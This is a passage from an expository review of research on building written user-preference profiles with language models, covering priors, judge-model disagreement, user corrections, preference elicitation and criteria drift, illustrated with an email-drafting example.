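The left side is the pull of the prior, which grows as β moves away from m and as s shrinks. The right side is the number of short picks beyond what β predicts.

Suppose the model assumes that the user likes detail and sets m to −1, which gives a 27% chance that the user picks the shorter draft. If the user then picks the shorter draft for four out of five emails, a wide prior (s = 1) lets β rise to 0.22 and the chance to 56%, which reverses the model's prediction. With a narrow prior (s = 1/16), the same choices move β only to −0.99, and the chance stays at 27%. If the user keeps picking the shorter draft 80% of the time, reaching an even chance takes about 4 choices with the wide prior and more than 850 with the narrow one. The number of choices grows with the square of the model's overconfidence, so a prior that is 16 times too narrow requires 256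 times as many.

The language model was overconfident when Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each trade-off in the Swiss travel survey. They had to widen its ranges about 16-fold before learning was as fast as with a prior with s = 1. They therefore ignored the ranges and used s = 1 throughout, which they had chosen using a separate group of Swiss travellers.

The model's eight answers about the same person varied far too little for their spread to serve as the prior's spread. A writer model that produces nearly the same profile eight times may therefore still have very little information about the user.

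With the wider prior, people's own choices soon mattered more than the prior's assumptions. For London trips, electric cars and beer, the wider prior was no more accurate than the uninformed prior after one observed choice. For Swiss travel, US cars and credit cards, it was still 2 to 4 points more accurate at the end.

A written profile has no such formula. The writer model mixes its assumptions with the user's choices in the same sentences, and whether a later choice changes those assumptions depends on how the model rewrites the text. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had models update a written memory of a user over eight messages. GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 19 inferred attributes after the first message to 125 after the last, and the model removed only 0.4% of them per round. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for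 the first time. The pilot covered only two fictional people, and the prompt told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Even so, Sun and colleagues found no case of any of the 12 models withdrawing an inference because of a contradiction.

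## Does another model read the profile in the same way?

A developer who moves a profile from one model to another needs both models to make the same choices from it. They may not, because they can interpret a criterion differently or disagree about which criterion matters most.

### When brief and polite conflict

Suppose a profile reads "Keep emails brief. Thank the recipient. Open with a greeting." The user has to turn down an invitation. Draft A does this in 15 words, with no greeting or thanks. Draft B includes both but is 90 words long. The first criterion favours draft A and the other two favour draft B.

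| Decision rule | How it works | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Each criterion has one vote | B, by two votes to one |
| Strict priority | The first criterion that applies decides | A |
| Judge model | A model reads the profile and both drafts, then picks one | Could be either |

The profile doesn't specify which rule to use. The majority vote also depends on how the writer model happened to divide up the criteria. If it had written "be polite" instead of the last two sentences, the vote would be tied. Strict priority depends on the order of the sentences, which may not reflect a ranking.

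The profile contains no rule about when politeness outweighs brevity, so a judge model has to supply its own. It might pick draft B here because a blunt refusal seems rude, and then pick the blunt draft when the user reminds a colleague about a timesheet. Those choices may be sensible, but another judge might supply a different rule.

Past choices can show which of two criteria matters more only if the criteria favoured different drafts. A profile with 5 criteria has 10 pairs that could conflict, and one with 30 has 435, most of which ten choices can't cover.

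### One list, several verdicts

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the decision rule matters. It uses the short principles that Inverse Constitutional AI extracts from preference pairs, and separates three roles. The discoverer proposes principles, as the writer model does here. The annotator applies each principle to each pair of answers and records whether the principle favours one of them or doesn't apply. The executor makes the final choice, and can be either a judge model that reads the whole list of principles or a formula that combines the annotator's votes.

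The team ran this process with six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. They used 800 training pairs and 400 test pairs from each of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, and 520 training pairs and 128 test pairs from AlpacaEval, a collection of preferences about how well answers follow instructions. For each model and dataset, they selected the 30 principles whose majority vote best matched people's choices in the training pairs.

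Given the same principles, the judge model and the majority vote picked the same answer in 73.4% of test pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The judge model predicted people's choices correctly 64.5% of the time. The majority vote was correct 60.7% of the time and strict priority, which follows whichever applicable principle was most accurate in training, 60.1%, so neither rule is clearly the one people were following. The averages imply that when the judge and the majority vote disagreed, the judge was right only about 57% of the time.

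The judge's small advantage may not come from the principles. On average, a principle applied to only about 17% of the test pairs, so the judge could often have used its own idea of a good answer. The comparison doesn't include a judge with no principles, so we can't tell how close to 64.5% the judge would have come without them. Clifford and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on both the list and the executor.

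They also tried to learn the decision rule from the training pairs. A decision tree, which checks one principle at a time, reached 58.0%, and a method that adds up many small trees reached 61.3%. One likely reason for the single tree's poor result is that a tree needs far more endpoints to represent majority voting than strict priority. With 29 principles, a priority rule needs only 59 endpoints. In a majority vote where every principle applies, the tree must find 15 votes for answer A before it can choose A. Each such endpoint leaves at most 14 votes unchecked, so it covers at most 2^14 of the 2^28 vote patterns in which A wins. The tree therefore needs at least 2^28 ÷ 2^14 = 16,384 endpoints, far more than there were training pairs.

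### Models disagree about single criteria too

Even one criterion can have several readings. In the email to the supplier, draft A opens with "Dear Mr Lindqvist" and draft B with "Hey Jonas". If the profile lists "polite", a model that reads it as "formal" will pick A, and one that reads it as "friendly" may pick B.

To see how often this happens, Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six models and had all six apply them. When two different models both considered a principle applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured in 72.2% of cases. A single model agreed with itself in 80.5% of cases when run twice. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the agreement between models, but its tables give that figure for a refined set of principles.)

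Different models disagreed on about 28% of votes, while two runs of the same model disagreed on about 20%. The 8-point gap is the best estimate of how much disagreement comes from models reading the profile differently. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models, agreed on about 66% of votes, and the other pairs on about 75%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1 agreed on 80%, about as often as two runs of one model, though the figures for single pairs are rough. Moving a profile between capable models may therefore change little about how it is read, but moving it to a very small model is riskier.

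### Rewriting the principles

Clifford and colleagues also tested ICAI+, a refinement procedure meant to fix weak principles before they reach the list. It tests each candidate on up to 100 training pairs and drops those that rarely apply or that agree with people less than about 55% of the time. If a principle is right in roughly 55% to 65% of the cases where it applies, a model rewrites it to correct its mistakes, using examples that the principle got right and wrong.

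The rewriting prompt includes an instruction to state conditions and exceptions. One resulting principle is to favour "concrete feature specifics, except when the prompt requests brevity". The email equivalent would be "keep emails brief, except when declining an invitation". Writing such an exception into the text resolves a conflict that the executor would otherwise have to resolve.

| | Original principles | Refined principles |
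|---|---|---|
| Share of test pairs to which a principle applies, on average | about 17% | about 50% |
| Judge model and majority vote agree | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy of the judge model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Different models agree on what a principle favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |

The refinement mostly helped the simple vote catch up with the judge in accuracy. Where the two still disagreed, the judge was right only about 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. This is useful to developers who want decisions people can check, because people can count the votes but can't see how a judge model weighed the principles.

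It raised the judge's own accuracy by only one point, which is within the margin of error. It also didn't make different models read the principles more alike. They agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied at all (80.9%, down from 82.8%), mainly because of GPT-5.4-nano, which may have struggled with the added conditions.

### From pooled choices to one user

All these principles describe the combined choices of many people, so some of the conflicts between principles may be disagreements between people. If half the annotators like brief answers and the other half like polite ones, no single rule will reproduce everyone's choices. One user is probably more consistent, so a single rule could fit that user better.

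But one user also provides far less evidence. Even with 520 or 800 training pairs, the majority vote's accuracy fell from 69.5% on those pairs to 60.7% on new ones, because the selection favoured principles that fit the training pairs by luck. With ten choices, this problem would be much worse. The refinement procedure has the same problem, since few users will ever supply 100 pairs for testing a principle.

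On Chatbot Arena, the majority vote became less accurate once the list grew beyond 20 to 30 principles, because weak principles outvoted better ones. A writer model that pads a profile with plausible sentences creates the same risk for any judge that weights every sentence equally.

Test accuracy can't show which list of principles is right, because lists with very different content can score almost the same. On PRISM, principles written by DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini reached 65.7% and 66.0%. DeepSeek's list rewarded answers that show understanding of the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini's included practical advice about cash flow. Such differences can come from the priors of the models that wrote the lists as well as from the data.

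The disagreement about what words mean should also occur in personal profiles, because "polite" is as ambiguous in one user's profile as in a list for thousands of people. A profile written in prose might give a model more context than a list does, but the study doesn't test that. A developer can easily check for ambiguity by giving the same profile to two judges. Where their choices differ more than the choices from two runs of one judge, the profile probably doesn't determine which choice is right.

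### Moving a profile to another judge

Ryan and colleagues tested transfer between models on PRISM by building SynthesizeMe prompts with one model and giving them to another as the judge. Prompts from weaker models still helped larger judges. GPT-4o-mini, the best judge, became more accurate even with prompts from Llama 3B, the smallest model tested. Prompts generally transferred well between models larger than 3B, and the judge's size mattered more than which model had built the prompt. A developer could therefore build prompts with a cheap model, or pay once for an expensive one and then run a cheaper judge.

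However, these prompts contain selected past choices as well as the profile. Llama 70B improved with the examples but not with the profile alone, so a larger judge here could also have inferred the user's criteria from the examples, regardless of the small model's profile. The trained summaries in *POPI* are better evidence that text alone can transfer, because they improved the answers of eight other models.

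A gain in accuracy doesn't show that two judges read a profile in the same way. If each is right 58% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they pick the same answer in 0.58² + 0.42², or 51%, of pairs. Both could be more accurate with the profile and still disagree on almost half the user's choices. Researchers would have to report how often the judges agree, as Clifford and colleagues did.

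### Knowing a preference and not following it

A model may also receive a clear preference and not act on it. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, found this with simulated users of a personal assistant. Each request, such as a coffee order, could go to any of six tools, and each user had their own probability of wanting each tool. A small statistical program learned these preferences from feedback over 500 requests per user.

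Qwen3-30B, an open model, received the program's current estimates as a percentage beside each tool's name. Its instructions were to use any tool the user named and otherwise to prefer the one with the highest percentage. Nine in ten requests named no tool, and for those the model did not choose the top-ranked tool 86.7% of the time. Gan and colleagues then tried three other ways of presenting the same preferences.

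| What the prompt contained | Top-ranked tool passed over | Accuracy on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 86.7% | 25.9% |
| Grades such as "strongly preferred" | 84.4% | 26.8% |
| Percentages and a strict rule to follow them | 68.8% | 31.0% |
| Counts of past successes | 61.0% | 29.9% |
| No preferences (the program itself picked the top-ranked tool) | 0% | 45.6% |

The model was right 41% to 46% of the time when it followed the ranking, and 12% to 17% of the time when it didn't. The higher figures are well below 100% because the simulated users didn't always want their favourite tool. Picking one of the other five tools at random would have been right about 11% of the time, so the model did little better than chance when it departed from the ranking.

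Gan and colleagues attribute this to language models being unreliable at carrying out a fixed rule. But they had set the model to give its most probable output each time, so random sampling is unlikely to be the main cause. Perhaps the model chose the tool whose name seemed to fit the request best. That works well when a request points to one tool. In a separate test where every request described what the right tool could do, the model reached 93% accuracy with no information about the user. Using the strict rule to push the model towards the ranking also lowered its accuracy from 96.4% to 89.2% on requests that named a tool.

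The figures for how often the ranking was ignored come only from this model. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better when given the percentages, with accuracies of 35% and 37%. But both reached 47% when the program picked the tool and the model only checked whether the user had named one.

Gan and colleagues also had Qwen3-30B write a profile of each user in the style of SynthesizeMe. The model was right 23.5% of the time with this profile and 23.7% with no history. They think the summary lost the exact proportions needed for the task, and say such profiles are better suited to preferences about style. The model may also have failed to use the information the profile did contain, just as it failed to use the percentages.

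A fixed program can't replace a judge for most decisions about emails, because somebody has to decide what counts as polite, but it can count words. If brevity comes first in a profile, a developer could have a program compare the lengths of the drafts and leave only the other criteria to the model.

### When judges agree with each other but not with people

When judge models interpret a criterion differently, rewriting it until they agree may not make their judgments sound, because models can agree for poor reasons. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a pitch for a for-profit school tutoring company in China. Judge models gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and projections, but none accounted for China's 2021 ban on such businesses.

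Song and colleagues also had three judges write their own scoring criteria for the same texts. The correlation between their scores was only about 0.24. Giving them the same five headings, such as content and style, restored 62% of the total agreement, though each judge still wrote its own criteria under them. This is partly expected, since judges with different criteria measure different things, but it means that two judges may agree because they share a format, without sharing an understanding of what the user wants.

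Averages can make judges look more consistent than they are. When Song and colleagues ranked 32 models by average score, the rankings from different judges had a correlation of 0.99, but for individual texts the correlation was 0.72. A profile has to work on individual texts, because the user wants the right draft of a particular email.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested the remedy on general scoring rubrics. Five judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues that people had already rated. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into smaller criteria where necessary. It then rewrote the criteria the judges disagreed on most, without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria in the same way.

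For the news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The control edits produced almost no rise, so choosing the contested criteria mattered. But the judges' agreement with human experts, measured by Kendall's tau, did not detectably improve. It changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a small improvement or decline is still possible. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the study's criteria for an effect.

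In all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after the editor rewrote the contested criteria than after it rewrote the others. These differences could be due to chance. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, so they may have been especially likely to interpret its wording in the same way.

A model can misjudge an answer even when the user's wishes are clear. One medical criterion is met only if the answer asks no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer failed because it asked such questions, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. This was a single test item, but the same problem could affect profiles, which contain many negative statements such as "dislikes long openings". A positive wording such as "gets to the point in the first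 sentence" may be safer.

Han and Kim suggest that their main result arose because the editor had evidence that judges read a criterion in several ways, but no information about which reading the human raters intended. In the email profile, it might replace "polite" with "uses a formal greeting and closing". Every judge would then choose the draft to Mr Lindqvist, which would be wrong if the user had meant "friendly". Han and Kim therefore recommend using the judges' disagreements to find unclear criteria, and a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria mean. For the email user, one choice between a formal draft and a friendly one of the same length would be a good start.

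## Can the user tell whether the profile is right, and correct it?

A developer can ask the user whether "polite" means formal or friendly. If the user can see the whole profile, they can also delete an invented job or add a missing criterion, which was one of the original reasons for writing profiles as text. But this works only if people can recognise a correct account of their own criteria, and two well-known findings in psychology suggest that they often can't.

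### Why approval is weak evidence

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), psychologist Bertram Forer describes giving 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handing them all the same written sketch as their individual result. He had put the sketch together mostly from an astrology book, and one of its 13 statements was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." On a scale from 0 to 5, the students gave the test an average of 4.3 for how well it had revealed their personality.

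The main reply is that the students were right to agree with the sketch, since most people are critical of themselves. That is true, but it doesn't make their approval better evidence, because they would have approved of the sketch whatever the test had found. Nearly anybody would likewise approve of an email profile that reads "values clear, well-organised messages".

A developer could learn more from the user by showing them their own profile alongside three strangers' profiles and asking which one is theirs. A user who guessed would be right 25% of the time, and if the profiles were generic, the user should do little better. This is a swap test with the user as the judge. The developer would first have to remove identifying details, such as a mention of suppliers, because the user could recognise those without recognising any criterion.

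The second finding comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory about what causes such choices, without observing the cause itself. In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked directly. In other experiments, participants' explanations of their own behaviour were much like those of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation.

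Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that many of these experiments were an unfair test, because participants couldn't know what the researchers had varied between groups. A shopper who examined the stockings from left to right and thought the last pair looked best may have reported her own experience accurately. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people are often right when the real cause is obvious. The email user who says "I picked it because it was short" may therefore be correct. But informality would be an equally plausible reason for the same choices, so the plausibility of the user's explanation is only weak evidence that it is correct.

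### Recognising what you watched

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test of approval in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*. For thousands of US users of a commercial video platform, they grouped recently watched videos by topic and had a language model write a short interest label for each group. Each participant saw three videos from one group. Those who remembered watching them then saw the label and rated how closely it summarised the videos' topic. Over 80% of them answered "very closely" or "extremely closely".

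The score is high, but the question was easy, because participants could see the videos and only had to check that a label, such as a programme's name, matched them. A label can match without explaining why the person watched. Participants also rated one label for one group of videos, so their ratings couldn't be used to detect other interests the model had missed. When Wang and colleagues investigated why some users were dissatisfied, they found that common problems included missing main interests, outdated interests, repetitive labels and interests inferred from sporadic viewing.

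In answer to a second question, 71% of people expressed strong interest in seeing more videos on the topic. That is closer to a prediction, but it still only records what people said about their future viewing. The platform also ran a live experiment for over 30 days, in which only some users' recommendations drew on the generated interests. Watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. Both gains were statistically significant, small percentages matter on a platform with billions of users, and the existing system was already highly optimised. Even so, we couldn't have predicted the size of these gains from the 80% figure.

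The live experiment also included labels for new topics that the model predicted a user might like. Users were 13.6% more likely to watch the videos they were shown from these predictions than those from the summaries of their past interests. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the platform's ranking system showed far fewer of the new-topic videos and presumably picked the most promising. Still, a label that users would accept as a description of their past interests isn't necessarily the best guide to what they will choose next.

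### Turning a correction into a prior

To find out whether corrections help, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, collected them and tested the corrected model on choices in two experiments. They preregistered both, fixing their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. In one experiment, 450 people chose the more ethical or understandable action in everyday moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch right now. Each participant made 20 choices.

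The preparation resembles the methods that propose principles from preference pairs, except that it needs no human choices. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads pairs of options and writes reasons someone might choose each one. It condenses these reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and action intensity for films, or privacy and moral integrity for dilemmas. It then compares options on each dimension, and a regression links the results to numerical representations of the options' text. Each option gets ten scores, and a person's preferences are represented by ten weights in the Bradley–Terry formula.

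About a third of the participants in each experiment only made choices. For this group, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared the ten named dimensions with ten random directions in the same numerical space. The named dimensions predicted held-out choices better, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Limiting the model to reasons people might plausibly have therefore improved its predictions even without corrections.

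The other participants saw the model's inferences after each choice. The system selected the three dimensions on which the two options differed most and turned each difference into a sentence, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". The wording had five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". A person who picked a film with far more action than the alternative would read that they love action, even if they picked it for the lead actor. One group could keep or remove each sentence, while the other could change it to any of the five levels.

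These edits then became a prior. For each dimension, the system averages the values of the sentences the person left in place or selected, counting a removed sentence as zero. It scales the resulting list of ten numbers, θ̄, to the same overall size as the estimate from the choices alone. The final weights θ are those that minimise

−Σ log P(choice t | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the choices. The second keeps all the weights small, and the third pulls them towards the user's edits with strength μ. When μ is zero, the edits have no effect. In *Agentic-Priors*, a language model supplied the centre of the prior, whereas here the user sets it by editing the model's suggestions.

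Suppose this system models the email user's five choices with two dimensions, brevity and informality. The choices determine only the sum of the two weights, about 1.4, and without edits the method gives each weight 0.7. In the sixth pair, which has a short formal draft and a long chatty one, each draft then has a 50% chance of being chosen. Suppose the user instead keeps "You value brevity" each time and removes "You value informality". After scaling, θ̄ is 0.99 for brevity and 0 for informality. If μ is small and λ is negligible, the choices still fix the sum at 1.4, but the edits fix the difference at 0.99. The weights become about 1.2 and 0.2, and the predicted chance that the user chooses the short draft rises to 73%.

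The edits settle the question that the choices left open. But if the user has the wrong theory and removes brevity instead, the chance falls to 27%, and the five choices would not reveal the mistake.

### When approval and accuracy came apart

At the end of the session, participants compared two profiles of themselves, one fitted with their edits and one without. The table shows how strongly they preferred the profile with the edits (zero means no preference) and how much the edits improved held-out accuracy. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated accuracy twice, once with settings such as μ that they tuned afterwards on other participants, and once with the settings that produced the profiles people saw.

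| Domain and type of edit | Accuracy gain, tuned settings | Accuracy gain, settings used in the session | Preference for the edited profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 points | +1.8 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 points | +1.1 points (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 points (not significant) | +0.1 points (not significant) | +1.07 |
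| Films, choose a level | +2.6 points | +0.5 points (not significant) | +1.37 |

For films, people who kept or removed sentences clearly preferred the edited profile, although their edits did not improve accuracy under either calculation. The authors highlight this result, but the contrast is more striking with the settings used in the session, because those are the profiles that participants judged. With those settings, neither kind of edit detectably improved predictions about films, yet the preference for the edited profiles was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas.

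Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that the preference was stronger for films because they are easier to talk about. Participants had also just spent about ten minutes correcting sentences about themselves, so a profile that included those corrections would naturally look right to them. They also rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate, but they rated only one prediction from each model and saw it before giving their opinion, so it could have influenced them.

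The gains for dilemmas are encouraging, but part of them may not come from users' self-knowledge. If a participant keeps every sentence unchanged, the prior is just an average of how the chosen options differed from the rejected ones. Pulling the weights towards that average could make an estimate of ten weights from 20 choices more stable, even without any edits from the user. A control that builds the prior from the unedited sentences would show how much the edits add.

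Simulations give a rough idea of how much better feedback could be. The simulated participants knew their own weights and made mistakes in 10% of their edits. With the session's settings, choosing levels improved accuracy on dilemmas by 5.7 points for simulated participants and 1.1 points for real people. Keeping or removing sentences improved it by 3.7 and 1.8 points, respectively. Each group had only 50 simulated participants, so the figures are imprecise, but they fit the idea that real people know less about their own weights or express them less consistently.

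Edits helped most after the first few choices. As people made more choices, the model without edits came to perform as well. This suggests that edits are especially useful for profiles written from five examples, when the choices alone leave the most uncertainty about a person's criteria. Developers should therefore ask for corrections early, although a mistaken correction can also do the most damage then.

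### What a deletion means

These experiments treat removing a sentence as saying that the dimension doesn't matter, but outside an experiment, people delete things for other reasons. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their chat histories, with links to the messages behind each one. The users reacted with more curiosity than concern, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable.

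Some of these inferences seemed wrong or distorted, and some participants wanted them corrected or removed. Others were accurate, but participants wanted them hidden or didn't think the system needed them. If the email user deletes "writes casually to senior colleagues" because it is embarrassing, a system that treats the deletion as a correction will start writing formal emails that the user doesn't want. A developer can avoid this by offering separate buttons for "this is wrong" and "this is true, but don't use it".

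Users can also edit only what the profile already covers. In *From Weights to Words*, participants could change the model's ten dimensions but could not add new ones. There was a dimension for family-friendly content, for example, but none for running time, so someone who picks films under two hours could not add that preference to the profile.

### Asking instead of inferring

A system can also ask users about their criteria without first guessing them from choices. For example, it could ask the email user "Do you mind if a short email is formal?" instead of relying on a preference pair that may never appear in the logs. As with edits, people may describe how they think they decide rather than how they actually do, so their answers need testing against later decisions.

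*Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of written descriptions and example films as information about a person's taste. In the study, 153 people wrote a short description of the films they liked and another of those they disliked, then named five films of each kind. Each person then rated 40 other films. A version of PaLM ranked these 40 films using the description of likes, the five liked films or both.

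For films the person hadn't seen, the ranking score was 0.571 with the description of their taste, 0.572 with the five films they named, and 0.570 with both, where 1 would be a perfect top ten. Adding dislikes made no meaningful difference. The description took a median of 67 seconds to write, compared with 174 seconds to name five films.

None of these scores was far above the 0.534 for recommending the most popular films to everyone, and each had a margin of error of almost 0.04, so the personal information may have added little. Some of the descriptions were also very general, such as one person's explanation that they liked comedies because comedies made them happy. The equal scores therefore may not mean that people describe their tastes well, since the five film titles were not very informative either.

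*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces GATE (generative active task elicitation), a method that prompts a language model to write the most informative next question given the user's answers so far. Depending on which of the three versions is used, the model writes examples for the user to judge, yes-or-no questions, or open questions, such as what hobbies the user enjoys and why. The experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 388 participants, who each spent up to five minutes on one method.

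The participants then judged test cases that the model had not used in its questions. They said which of 16 articles they would read, in which of 28 situations stealing a loaf of bread would be acceptable, or which of 54 strings looked like valid email addresses. GPT-4 read the conversation and estimated the probability that the participant would say yes in each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues measured how far this score rose above its starting point after each minute, so the measure rewarded fast improvement as well as a good final result.

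On this measure, open questions did better than user-written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and about as well for the bread scenarios. For articles, they also did better than having participants label real examples. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and many said the questions brought up considerations they hadn't thought of. But the advantage was partly speed, and after the full five minutes the differences were not always significant. A measure based on separating the "yes" cases from the "no" cases also showed smaller gains, with much more noise.

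### Checking answers against earlier decisions

In GATE, the judge model reads the raw conversation. CLIPR, the system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), uses a model to turn the user's answers into a short list of rules. It first looks at a few sample tasks to find the preferences that would affect them. For a kitchen assistant, it might ask whether the user prefers cold or hot drinks and, if the answer is cold, write "Always serve drinks cold". If accuracy later drops unexpectedly, it can ask another question and revise the rules.

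In a study with 30 participants, CLIPR chose the preferred action in 84.0% of familiar kitchen situations, compared with 69.5% for GATE. In situations that differed from the sample tasks, the two were close, at 87.3% and 85.3%. Nearly all participants (96.7%) agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately. Approval was again higher than accuracy, though the two aren't directly comparable. The study kept one preference profile fixed across the methods, so its accuracy figures measure how well each method recovered that profile, not how well it predicted people's later choices.

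CLIPR's most useful idea for correcting profiles is to accept new rules only if they are at least as accurate as the old ones on the decisions made since the last revision. Hyk and Saisubramanian tested this check with a simulated user who gave deliberately misleading answers. Across three datasets, 8 of 33 proposed revisions passed the check, and average accuracy was 2 to 11 points higher than without it. A similar check could catch a user's mistaken theory about their own criteria, as long as their earlier choices contradict it.

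The check can also reject a correct revision. Suppose the email user gets a promotion and now wants formal emails. A rule favouring formality matches only one of the five earlier choices, while the old rule matches four. If every later choice favours formality, the system has to collect three more before the new rule fits as well as the old one. Until then, it will treat the user's correction as an error. Hyk and Saisubramanian state that CLIPR assumes stable preferences.

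### Criteria that change while people grade

Judging examples can also change people's criteria within a single session. Shreya Shankar, J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's answers automatically. The tool suggests criteria, the developer marks some answers as good or bad, and the tool selects the checks that agree best with those marks.

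In a study by Shankar and colleagues, nine experienced practitioners thought of new criteria as they graded answers and came across failures they hadn't expected. They also reinterpreted criteria they already had. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they had to grade answers to find out what their criteria were. Some criteria depended on the particular answers they had seen, so careful questioning at the start would not have produced them.

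The study was small and qualitative, and its participants judged whether answers did a job properly, not whether they suited personal taste. Later evidence is only indirect. Li and colleagues compared people who had answered GATE's questions with people who had written descriptions, and found that about the same share of each group said yes to each test case. The questions therefore didn't shift the group's answers in one direction, but individuals could still have moved in opposite directions. Sanner and colleagues had participants rewrite their descriptions after naming the ten films, and the new versions led to equally good recommendations. But participants already knew those films, so naming them was unlikely to bring up anything unexpected. A direct test would have the same people make a long series of judgments and then repeat the early ones.

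The first problem with a profile fixed after five examples is that some criteria won't have come up yet. Suppose the email user would be annoyed by a draft that promises something on their behalf, and one draft in ten does this. Five pairs contain ten drafts, so there is a 35% chance that none includes such a promise. With 20 pairs, the chance falls to about 1.5%. The user may not know that they care about such promises, in which case asking them to check the profile wouldn't help.

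A second problem is that the five choices may reflect different criteria. If the user picked the first two drafts for their length and then began to notice tone, a writer model that treats all five choices equally will describe a mixture of criteria that the user never held. When researchers split choices by time, as Ryan and colleagues did, the held-out choices come last, so any such change also counts against the profile.

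A developer can look for drift in users' criteria by repeating some pairs. Changed answers alone don't show drift, because people are inconsistent even when their criteria stay the same, which limits how accurate a profile can be. But suppose users repeat their choice on 82% of recent pairs and only 60% of their earliest ones. Ordinary slips should affect both about equally, so the difference would suggest that the criteria have changed, or at least weakened, over time. The developer could then give recent choices more weight and ask the user about the criteria that are based mainly on early ones.
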